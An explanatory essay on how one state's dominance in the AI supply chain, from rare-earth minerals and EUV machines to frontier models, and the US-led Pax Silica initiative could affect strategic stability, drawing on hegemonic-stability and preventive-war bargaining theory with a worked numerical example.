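# How one state's dominance in digital and AI technology can destabilise relations between states

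## Who controls which parts of AI, and what strategic stability means

Technological hegemony is one state's power to decide whether, and on what terms, other states can use a technology they need. That state can grant access, watch what users do with the technology, set the price, or cut them off. Talk of "technological supremacy" goes back to the 1950s, when Americans worried about losing it to the Soviet Union. Today the argument is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI) and mainly involves the United States and China. Scholars disagree about whether technological hegemony makes wars and arms races more or less likely.

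Part of that disagreement depends on who makes what. AI is built in layers, each of which needs the ones beneath it: minerals, chipmaking machines, chip designs, factories, memory, data centres and finally models. Market share matters at every layer, and so does how long others would need to replace the leader.

### The AI stack, from minerals to models

China leads in the minerals at the bottom of the AI supply chain. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips for telecommunications, high-performance computers and weapons, according to *Gallium*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (Schnebele, 2026). It also mines about 60% of the rare earths used in permanent magnets, refines over 90% of them and makes almost 95% of the finished magnets, according to *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* by the International Energy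 Agency (IEA). For the other minerals that the IEA follows, the top refining country (usually China, though Indonesia for nickel) had an average share of 72% in 2025, up from 70% in 2023.

Even partly replacing China in rare earth refining and magnet production would take about a decade. Existing and announced refineries in newer producing regions could process around two-thirds of the rare earths those regions expect to mine by 2035, and their planned magnet plants could use only a third. Refineries outside China also cost 20% to 150% more to build, sometimes more than that, and about 50% more to run, so few private investors will cover the extra cost alone.

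A single Dutch company, ASML, controls the next layer. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML makes every EUV machine in the world, and the technology site Gizmodo notes that no substitute exists. Nobody can say with certainty when a replacement will be available. ASML itself worked on EUV for roughly two decades before its customers used it to make chips in volume.

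American firms dominate chip design. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a compilation by the bank MUFG, gives Nvidia over 80% of the market for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models. Gizmodo puts Nvidia's share at 90%, but it counts only graphics processors, and Google and Amazon design other types of AI chip. Nvidia's customers can switch to those chips fairly soon, but they are also American designs. Switching to non-American designs is much harder. The main alternative is China's Huawei, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI attributes this to manufacturing limits and buggy, poorly documented software, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

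Nvidia has its chips made by foundries, factories that build chips to other firms' designs, and mainly by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. These shares cover older, simpler chips too. For the most advanced chips alone, *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share above 90%.

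Nearly all of that production is in Taiwan. The Trump administration wants American plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, Taiwan has called a 40% shift of chip capacity "impossible". Tom's Hardware reports that a Taiwanese research firm expects TSMC to keep its lead until at least 2032. Some evidence points the other way. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. But a first product is a long way from mass production, and TrendForce found that AI orders kept TSMC's lines for the two preceding generations fully booked in the months that followed.

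AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold about 88% of this market, according to Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026). That analysis is unsigned, so it is weaker evidence than the other sources here. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory, which implies that Chinese memory makers will not be able to replace the foreign supply within two years.

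Most users of AI rent time on chips from a cloud company rather than buying their own. Amazon held 26% of the world's cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% and China's Alibaba 4%, according to Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Using customs records, it separately finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up on American soil and about 10% in China. The 71% figure measures ownership and the 72% figure measures location, so their closeness is a coincidence. A country that wants its own data centre can put up the building in a year or two, but it still depends on suppliers lower in the stack for the chips.

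Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, are at the top. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) places the United States and China firmly in the lead. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The two countries' models, however, are only months apart in capability.

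How quickly a business or state could replace an American model depends on the replacement it wants. A business can switch to another supplier's model in weeks, but a state that insists on training its own needs all the lower layers first. Open-weight models fall between these options. Anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's continuing consent. The developer cannot recall those files once they are public, so models are the hardest layer to withdraw from people who already have them.

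No state controls every part of the AI stack. The American position depends on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that only a coalition can match China's scale, because China has a protected home market and vast production capacity. This raises the question of how Washington can stop a Taiwanese company from selling a chip made with a Dutch machine.

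### Owning, governing and licensing

A state can control a piece of technology by owning the facility, by having legal jurisdiction over the firm that owns or runs it, or by holding a patent that others must license or a component that they must buy. Different states often hold these forms of control over the same technology.

A government that owns a plant on its own soil decides what the plant makes and who gets it. If a foreign firm owns the plant, the host government still has some power over it, because international law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory. Germany, for example, can inspect, tax or close a data centre in Frankfurt no matter who owns it.

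International law also lets a state regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. If an American company runs servers in Frankfurt, an American court cannot send police there, but the company's headquarters, executives and much of its money are in the United States. The government can therefore fine the company or prosecute its managers until head office changes what the servers do. Both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data on request, wherever it is stored.

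*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these tended to be large and made up 48% of total investment value, and 56% of the value of projects with reported AI uses. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of total value. These figures are rough because data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, the sample includprojects that were still only planned, and no operator could be identified for 36% of the value. The true American share could be well above 48%, or below it if the large planned projects fell through.

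Governments that build data centres at home for digital sovereignty, meaning the ability to run essential digital systems without another state's permission, may therefore gain less of it than they expected. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes the same point about rules on where data must be stored, arguing that autonomy depends on ownership, supply chains and the physical location of hardware, and that many countries have no significant AI hardware. The European Union, which depends heavily on American cloud firms, is now debating a law on the problem. Still, Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from actual control. Several governments can claim legal authority over the same data centre, and which one prevails depends on enforcement power, treaties and whether the company cooperates.

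The United States has some control over chips made in Taiwan because making them depends on American technology. An export control is a legal rule that restricts the transfer of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Ordinarily it applies to goods leaving the country that imposes it, but the American "foreign direct product rule" also covers goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The rule applies only to the products, buyers and destinations listed in the regulations, so the legal blog Law in Action overstates its reach when it describes it as covering anything with American technology anywhere in its supply chain. Where the rule does apply, it is powerful. TSMC cannot run its factories without tools, parts and servicing from the United States and its allies, so it obeyed when Washington barred it, from 2022, from selling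 advanced chips to China. The AI Futures Project concludes that this dependence puts TSMC inside the American sphere of influence.

Epoch AI estimates that, despite the ban, smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

Patents work in a similar way, and China has the advantage in some areas. Patents cover much of grain boundary diffusion, a process used to make high-performance magnets. The IEA counts only one equipment supplier outside China, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. China also introduced its own rule in October 2025 for foreign-made goods containing its rare earths, then suspended it for a year.

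### Hegemony, a lead and a monopoly

*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, defines a hegemon as a state that is strong enough to maintain the main rules governing relations between states, and willing to do so, though people also use "hegemony" loosely for any kind of lead. In AI, hegemonic control means that one state can grant, monitor, price or withdraw other states' access to a technology they need.

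A state can use technology to put pressure on others when it holds a chokepoint, a part of a network that many depend on, few control and nobody can quickly replace, and has the legal means and the will to close it. A lead in AI does not give a state much to threaten others with if the second-best model is nearly as good and anyone can download it. A monopoly is not enough either. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of EUV machines, but it does not set the rules for who may buy them on its own. The machines contain American technology, so the United States also influences where they go, even though it makes none.

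### Sensitive or vulnerable

Keohane and Nye also distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability, which helps explain why replacement time matters. A country is *sensitive* to a supply cut if the cut hurts before it has had time to change its policies. It is *vulnerable* if the cut still hurts after it has done everything it reasonably can to adapt. High vulnerability gives the supplier lasting power, while a country with high sensitivity but low vulnerability suffers mostly until it adapts.

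Gallium shows how far the two can diverge. China has a 99% share and banned sales to the United States from December 2024 until November 2025, yet by Schnebele's estimates American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, at an average price about 30% higher. Much of it was probably Chinese gallium arriving through third countries, since so little is produced elsewhere. Idle plants outside China could make about 100,000 kilograms a year, against reported American consumption of 19,000. Restarting them and purifying the output looks like a problem that money can fix, although the equipment for the purest grades comes from one or two suppliers.

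Rare earth magnets are harder to classify. When China restricted seven heavy rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers cut production or stopped for a time, which is a sign of sensitivity. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, and that a diversified magnet supply chain would need about $60 billion of investment. That sum is modest for a group of rich countries, but they would spend it over ten years and remain exposed throughout. A country without access to EUV machines cannot buy an alternative at any price, so it is fully vulnerable until it invents its own.

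Published estimates of exposure often measure only short-term exposure. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in chip supply. It traces chips through input-output tables, which show what each industry currently buys from the others, so the estimate is a better guide to the first months of a cut-off than to the tenth year.

### Strategic stability

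Strategic stability is a condition in which no state has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to enter an arms race in peacetime. The idea comes from Cold War nuclear strategists.

*Crisis stability* means that when tension is high, neither side gains much by attacking first. Egypt and Israel lacked it in June 1967. Each had an air force that the other could destroy on the ground, so whichever attacked first would have an enormous advantage. Israel attacked first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a morning.

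*Arms-race stability* means that neither side can gain much by building more weapons or feels it must build them to avoid falling behind. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because defences on one side would have pushed the other to build enough missiles to get through them. Arms-race stability differs from crisis stability, in which neither side has reason to strike first, and either can exist without the other. For much of the Cold War both powers had submarines that could survive any first strike, which made a sudden attack pointless, but they kept adding warheads.

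Neither kind of instability requires an aggressor. In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. A government that hoards advanced chips or restricts their sale may only want to protect itself, but its rival sees what those chips could do, cannot be sure of the motive, and prepares for the worst. The first government then faces the same uncertainty about its rival's preparations.

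There are five main views of how one state's dominance in AI affects stability. Theorists of hegemonic stability hold that a single leading power keeps order, because it has both the means and the interest to supply rules and protection that others will not provide. Scholars of preventive war argue that a growing lead invites attack, because the leader cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength and its rivals know that waiting will only weaken them. Scholars of economic networks argue that whoever controls the networks that others share can spy on them or shut them out, which makes partners dependent. The Chinese government maintains that American technological hegemony is itself the threat to stability, and that export controls are used to hold other countries down. Sceptics of all these views argue that no lead in AI will last long enough, or be decisive enough, to let one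 state impose its will on the rest.

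## The case that one leading power keeps order

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of 1929 spread so far and lasted so long because nobody was managing the world economy. Before 1914 Britain had bought other countries' goods when demand was weak, lent abroad when their credit dried up, and supplied cash in banking panics. By 1931 it could not afford to. The United States could, but it had raised its tariffs the year before and did too little when Austria's largest bank collapsed. Countries then protected themselves in ways that harmed one another. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needs a single country to stabilise it.

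Open markets and safe sea lanes benefit everyone who trades, even those who pay nothing towards them, so each state would rather let others pay. Suppose that patrolling a sea route costs 100 and is worth 200 to its users in total. If five states share the trade equally, each gains 40, so none will pay for the patrol alone. If one state has 60% of the trade, it gains 120, which leaves it 20 ahead even if it pays the full cost.

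The political scientist Robert Gilpin described a less generous leader in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, the dominant state writes rules that suit it, provides security, protects property and collects revenue in return. Other states put up with this as long as they would lose more than they would gain by overturning the rules. Over time, the leader's costs rise, its technology spreads and others grow faster. In Gilpin's reading of history, a great war then usually decided who would write the next rules.

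The historical evidence for this theory is thin. There have been only two modern leaders, Britain and the United States, and economists dispute Kindleberger's interpretation of them. Barry Eichengreen's *Golden Fetters* (1992) blames the spread of the Depression mainly on the gold standard, which stopped governments from easing credit. Countries that left gold early also recovered early, without a leader's help. Britain did not run the pre-1914 gold standard alone, either. When the London bank Barings nearly failed in 1890, the Bank of England had to get gold from France and Russia.

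### A gap too wide to challenge

William Wohlforth extended the argument from trade to war in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). A unipolar system has one state far stronger than any other, as the United States was after the Soviet collapse. Great powers have often fought over who should lead, or because one of them misjudged its chances. Wohlforth argued that a wide enough gap in power removes both causes, because no other state can expect to take the lead and the likely winner of a war is obvious. He also expected American primacy to last, because it was economic, military and technological at once, and because any challenger in Europe or Asia would alarm its neighbours long before it caught up with the United States.

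AI meets these conditions only in part. The United States is far ahead in chips and computing power but only months ahead in models, and China has nuclear weapons and a dominant position in rare earths. Such an uneven lead allows the misjudgement that a wide gap should prevent. Beijing could judge its strength by models and Washington by chips, and each could conclude that it held the stronger position.

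Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to have a larger lead over China in AI. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that the great danger is a close race, because rivals a couple of months apart would have no time to make their systems safe. A lead of perhaps two years would give the United States and its allies that time. It would also let them offer China a deal once China could see that it was losing. China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread in return for a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference. The United States would then resemble Kindleberger's leader, which supplies order because it gains from order. The argument assumes that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else and keep that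 position. Many people dispute this. The argument also assumes that China would not try to stop the gap from widening, though Aschenbrenner himself worries about last-ditch sabotage.

The American government openly adopted the goal of primacy in its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), which begins with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Under the plan, Washington would offer American chips, models, software, applications and technical standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, because it expected countries it turned away to buy from its rivals. It would also tighten export controls and urge allies to adopt the same ones. If allies sold China what American firms could not, Washington would use tariffs or the foreign direct product rule.

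An executive order issued the same day set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and data-centre equipment to models and applications, and the Commerce Department chooses which ones get priority for federal loans and guarantees. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, has called the programme an effort to "share the benefits of American AI technologies", Lokmat Times reports.

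A supplier can withhold AI from particular users, unlike the goods that Kindleberger had in mind. A navy that clears pirates from a sea lane protects every ship there, but a cloud company can cut off a single customer, and its government can order it to. Because the leader can exclude anyone who does not pay, it has more reason to supply AI than to supply a true public good, but its customers also have more to fear from it.

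### Knowing who is ahead

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different case for fast progress in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues published by the research organisation RAND. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which she means a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. Governments can count a rival's missiles, but they cannot easily see its code, data or private computing clusters, so they assume the worst. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's intentions and stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

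Faster development would shorten that period. AGI could then help governments foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and if both sides had similar forecasts, they would misread each other less. For this to work, governments and companies must be able to follow one another's progress through published test results, disclosures about models and the amount of computing used. Kreps says the AI Action Plan helps because it supports open-weight models, which anyone can examine. She concedes that a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides its own is worse off, and that China might prefer secrecy.

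Her argument supports hegemony less than it first appears to, because her conditions could hold between two equal powers that see each other's work, but not under a leader that keeps its lead secret. Clarity could also be dangerous, since a government that is certain it is falling behind has more reason to consider a preventive attack.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. If Brundage is right, the murky period will be short whatever governments decide, but they will have very little time to build the transparency that Kreps is counting on.

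### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, is the nearest thing to a hegemonic order for AI. Its name is Latin for "silicon peace". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* points out that "pax" with a modifier, as in Pax Romana, means peace under a dominant power, and adds that AI's importance in world politics has so far been anything but stabilising.

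Seven countries signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026): the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The two most obvious non-signatories were the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC. Dutch officials attended the launch without signing, Science|Business reports, and Taiwan attended as a guest.

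The signatories agreed to work together on every layer of the AI stack, from minerals to frontier models. They would reduce "excessive dependencies", act against dumping and overcapacity (the text does not name China), and cooperate in enforcing their respective rules on sensitive technology. The promise that matters most for hegemonic stability theory is that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack". The text, which Japan's foreign ministry published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), has no deadlines, sums of money or penalties, and no procedure for cases where one member cuts off another's supplies. An earlier report of the launch, NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, carried a harsher version, which referred to "coercive dependencies" instead of "excessive dependencies"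 and included a pledge to keep networks free from control by "entities of concern".

Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that contains no new semiconductor policy and is mainly a signal to the rest of the world. Washington already had export controls, subsidies and mining agreements with many of the same countries.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. In *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), Helberg told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar had never before signed the same document, which he took as proof that shared supply chains can matter more than shared ideology. But he had also said that members must be "fundamentally aligned with the United States on broader geopolitical issues". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes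 that some critics in India saw a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints.

#### Europe argues over joining

The European Union took longest to decide. On 27 March 2026 its member governments failed to authorise the European Commission to negotiate entry into the initiative. According to Paulic's *Semiconductors*, France feared that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests and that the United States would dominate its governance. French diplomats denied that they stood alone. They told Agence Europe that seven other governments had also asked for clarification and challenged Washington's refusal to negotiate (*Pax Silica and semi-conductors*, 2026).

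Speaking for the United States in Brussels that spring, Helberg called the EU "a Caligulan bureaucracy" and attacked its Digital Markets Act, the competition law under which it has fined Apple and Meta. He also warned that Europe was falling a generation behind in technology, Nextgov reported in *State official to EU*. Meanwhile, Sweden and Finland signed the initiative individually. By mid-April, Italy, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands had joined them in calling for the EU to sign promptly, while France still wanted to know how much say the EU would have in running it, Paulic reported in *Pax Silica*.

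In *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for Euronews that France was framing Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe. He named no official who had used the word "colonise", so it may be his paraphrase. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour of Pax Silica and wanted the EU to present a united front towards Washington.

Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* quotes some of the Commission's reassurances to member states. The Commission said the declaration was "not legally binding" and that the EU would keep its own export controls and screening of foreign investment. It also said it would ask the United States to confirm an August 2025 promise that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions.

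The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in late June, on the 23rd according to the Financial Times, as cited in Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) described membership as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. Critics feared that Europe was instead locking itself into an American-designed technology stack and American export controls, as The Next Web summarised in *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Because the declaration is non-binding, the critics probably overstated the legal danger, but it also cannot guarantee Europe any chips.

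#### What members have received so far

By August 2026 Pax Silica had 25 signatories, ITIF reports, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on access to AI. On 15 November ten governments went further and endorsed a San Francisco Declaration, in which they proposed working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security. None of the ten listed in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) is in the EU. This need not mean a split between the EU and the other members, since Helberg had called the meeting a founders' retreat and many later members from outside Europe did not sign either.

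Money has been slower to arrive. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), a report from a minor outlet, could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. By mid-November the outlet had also found no confirmed award for a project worth up to $50 million to verify AI-related cargo, starting in Panama. The full $250 million would be less than half of one per cent of the $60 billion that the IEA thinks a diversified magnet supply chain would need, though the State Department hopes that private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add to it. So far Washington has mostly supplied meetings and a framework, far less than Kindleberger expected of a stabiliser.

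### Wars with small states

Nuno Monteiro disputed Wohlforth's conclusion in *Unrest Assured* (2011), pointing out that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Those two decades accounted for more than a quarter of the country's total time at war, though they made up less than a tenth of its history.

Monteiro accepts that a world with only one great power cannot have a war between great powers. The leader can still fight small states that defy it, and small states can fight each other. During the Cold War, a government that fell out with one superpower could look to the other for protection. In a unipolar world it has no other patron, so it has strong reason to arm itself, if possible with nuclear weapons, and the leader has a reason to attack before it can do so. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Washington justified by claiming that Iraq had weapons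 that turned out not to exist, is consistent with this argument.

Wohlforth's defenders can fairly reply that these wars, though terrible, killed far fewer people than the two world wars did. Two decades of one country's choices, in a period that included the attacks of September 2001, are also a poor basis for a general law. But the small sample weakens Wohlforth's argument just as much. When there were still two superpowers, before 1991, the great powers had already gone decades without fighting each other directly, and nuclear weapons may explain the peace in both periods.

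At present, states that Washington shuts out of American AI can still download Chinese open-weight models and buy Huawei's chips in small quantities. By Monteiro's reasoning, these alternatives should make them less desperate. Their availability also means that the United States lacks the unrivalled position on which Wohlforth's argument depends.

### What the leader can charge

Kindleberger's critics also doubted the leader's generosity. Duncan Snidal, in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), noted that a state strong enough to provide a good for everyone is usually strong enough to make the others pay for it, perhaps more than it is worth to them. The leader can also stop providing the good. In August 1971 the United States ended the exchange of dollars for gold, the basis of the world's monetary system, and put a 10% surcharge on imports. It lifted the surcharge in December,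 after its allies agreed to revalue their currencies.

There are signs that the leading power expects something in return in AI too. The EU's trade agreement with Washington includes a plan to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. In the Philippines, the head of the government's base-conversion authority said in May 2026 that the United States had asked for a planned Pax Silica industrial zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff. Manila refused, and Helberg denied having sought immunity. Washington can also cut off supply suddenly. Eleven days before the EU signed, it used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

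Defenders of American leadership answer that Washington would be foolish to exploit its partners. They argue that customers who feel cheated will turn to China, as the AI Action Plan warns, and that Washington needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips as much as their makers need the American market. According to Jewish Insider, Helberg cites the technology industries that Israel and the UAE have built with American products as evidence that the United States is not serving only itself. But these two governments are unusually close to Washington, so their success is weak evidence of how a partner would fare during a quarrel. The commercial argument is stronger, but commercial pressure works slowly. A partner that needs years to replace its supplier cannot threaten to leave next month, and a government that wants something badly enough may accept the lost sales.

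A leading state can also agree to limits on how it uses its power. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argued that the United States made its power acceptable after 1945 by working through institutions in which its allies had a say. The Pax Silica declaration gives members no vote and no forum for complaints, so France had good reason to ask how much influence Europe would have.

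## The case that a growing lead invites preventive attack

An institution that limits a leading state's power reassures other states only if they expect the leader to respect it even after growing stronger. Nobody can guarantee that, because no court or police force stands above states. A state that is growing stronger therefore cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, which is known as the commitment problem. Its rival may then prefer to attack now to prevent it from growing stronger.

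Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that fighting destroys things that both sides want. Two governments that agree on who would probably win could divide the disputed land or money accordingly instead of fighting. He found two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree to this. They may have secret information about their own strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may know that one side will later have good reason to break the deal.

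The second reason explains preventive war. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it would promise to keep its demands modest. But once it is strong, it will demand more, and its rival will have to agree. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion.

Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which might break up Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon does not think this fear caused the First World War by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear did make them more willing to risk war.

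### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, such as the income from a region. Each values next year's income at 90% of this year's (a discount factor, δ, of 0.9), so the stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability d = 0.5. War permanently destroys a share c = 0.2 of the prize, and the winner keeps the rest. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to the declining state.

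If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the declining state would win a war only with a lower probability, d′. The rising state will then offer it just enough to make fighting pointless, which is 0.8 × d′ a year. Seen from today, those later payments are worth 7.2 × d′. The declining state fights if

d(1 − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δd′(1 − c)/(1 − δ)

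or, with these numbers, if 4 is greater than 1 + 7.2d′. That is true whenever d′ is below about 0.42, so a fall in its chance of winning from 50% to 40% is enough to start a war that both sides would rather avoid.

But if a nuclear war would destroy 90% of the prize, fighting is worth only 0.5 to the declining state. It can get 1 this year by staying at peace, so it never fights, however weak it expects to become.

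The result also depends on who gains from keeping the peace. In the example, as in Fearon's model, the rising state makes the later offers and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, let the declining state make the offers and keep the savings, which gives it much more reason to wait. The table shows how low the declining state's future chance of winning must fall, from 50% today, before it attacks.

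| Share of the prize that war destroys | Rising state keeps the savings from peace | Declining state keeps the savings from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Below 44% | Below 42% |
| 20% | Below 42% | Below 17% |
| 50% | Below 33% | Never attacks |
| 90% | Never attacks | Never attacks |

Cheap attacks are dangerous in both versions. Sabotaging a data centre with malicious software costs far less than invading a country, so it belongs near the top of the table. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, observes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state has little reason to hold back from a cheap attack, even one that will probably fail.

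However, the expected loss from sabotage must include the chance of escalation. If an operation loses the attacker 2% of the prize but has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a nuclear war that destroys 90% of it, the average loss is about 11%. That is still too low to rule out an attack in either version of the example. Governments that would never choose a nuclear war may therefore still risk one. Sabotage also achieves less than victory. The example assumes that the winner keeps the prize for ever, whereas wrecking a data centre delays its owner by months or years, and the saboteur may have to strike again.

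The example also simplifies by treating each state as a single decision-maker that knows the odds and cares only about the average outcome. Powell shows that leaders may start a war that is bad for their country if winning it would help them stay in office. The example also leaves out a rising state's option to give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by letting their rivals gain some too. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China would share the peaceful benefits of AI, but Washington could later take those benefits back. Handing over chips or models would do more to solve the commitment problem, but it is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to that.

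### How quickly AI could shift power

Slow decline rarely leads to war in these models. A rising state can make concessions that satisfy a rival losing a little strength each year, because each year's loss is smaller than what war would destroy. Powell found that bargaining fails when the shift in a single step is too large. If both states are very patient and war destroys 20% of the prize, bargaining fails only if the declining state's chance of winning drops by more than 25 percentage points in one step.

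Few technologies have moved the balance of power that fast, but AI might if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Each generation would then build a better one, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. This might soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages may already be visible, since AI agents now do a crucial share of the programming behind new AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that a small American lead could compound into a much larger one.

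AI could also weaken the usual penalty for breaking promises. A state that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this penalty would not matter to a state with a decisive strategic advantage, because by definition nobody could constrain it. The essay puts the chance that the sole owner of superintelligence would gain such an advantage at more than 50%. It offers little support for the figure, and the claim is among the most disputed in the debate.

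There are good reasons to expect a slower shift. Even with a brilliant weapon design, a state still has to procure and manufacture the weapon and train people to use it, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. If he is right, military power will shift in several smaller steps, and the two sides will have a chance to bargain at each one.

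Before attacking, a rival would also have to be fairly sure of the threat. Patell and Guest list three things it might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. A government that gave each of these even odds and treated them as independent would see a one-in-eight chance of disaster. In the worked example, where war destroys 20% of the prize, a one-in-six chance of losing all power to resist is enough to make attack worthwhile. The threshold rises to two in three if the declining state keeps the savings from peace. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that moderate doubt could prevent a war in one bargaining situation and barely matter in another.

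### Misjudging who is ahead

Preventive war can happen even when both sides agree about their relative strength, but disagreement creates a separate danger. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win any war and so saw no need to compromise. Fearon explains that Japan could not simply correct their mistake, because the Russians would not have believed boasts about the Japanese army, and a detailed account of how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

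AI capabilities present the same difficulty. According to the LessWrong essay, satellites can find data centres and give a rough idea of their capacity, but they cannot show which algorithms run inside. Rivals can tell even less when companies keep their best models for internal use. Rendall and colleagues also say that existing assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. A government with a powerful hacking tool also faces Japan's problem, because it could prove the tool's worth only by revealing weaknesses that its rival would then fix.

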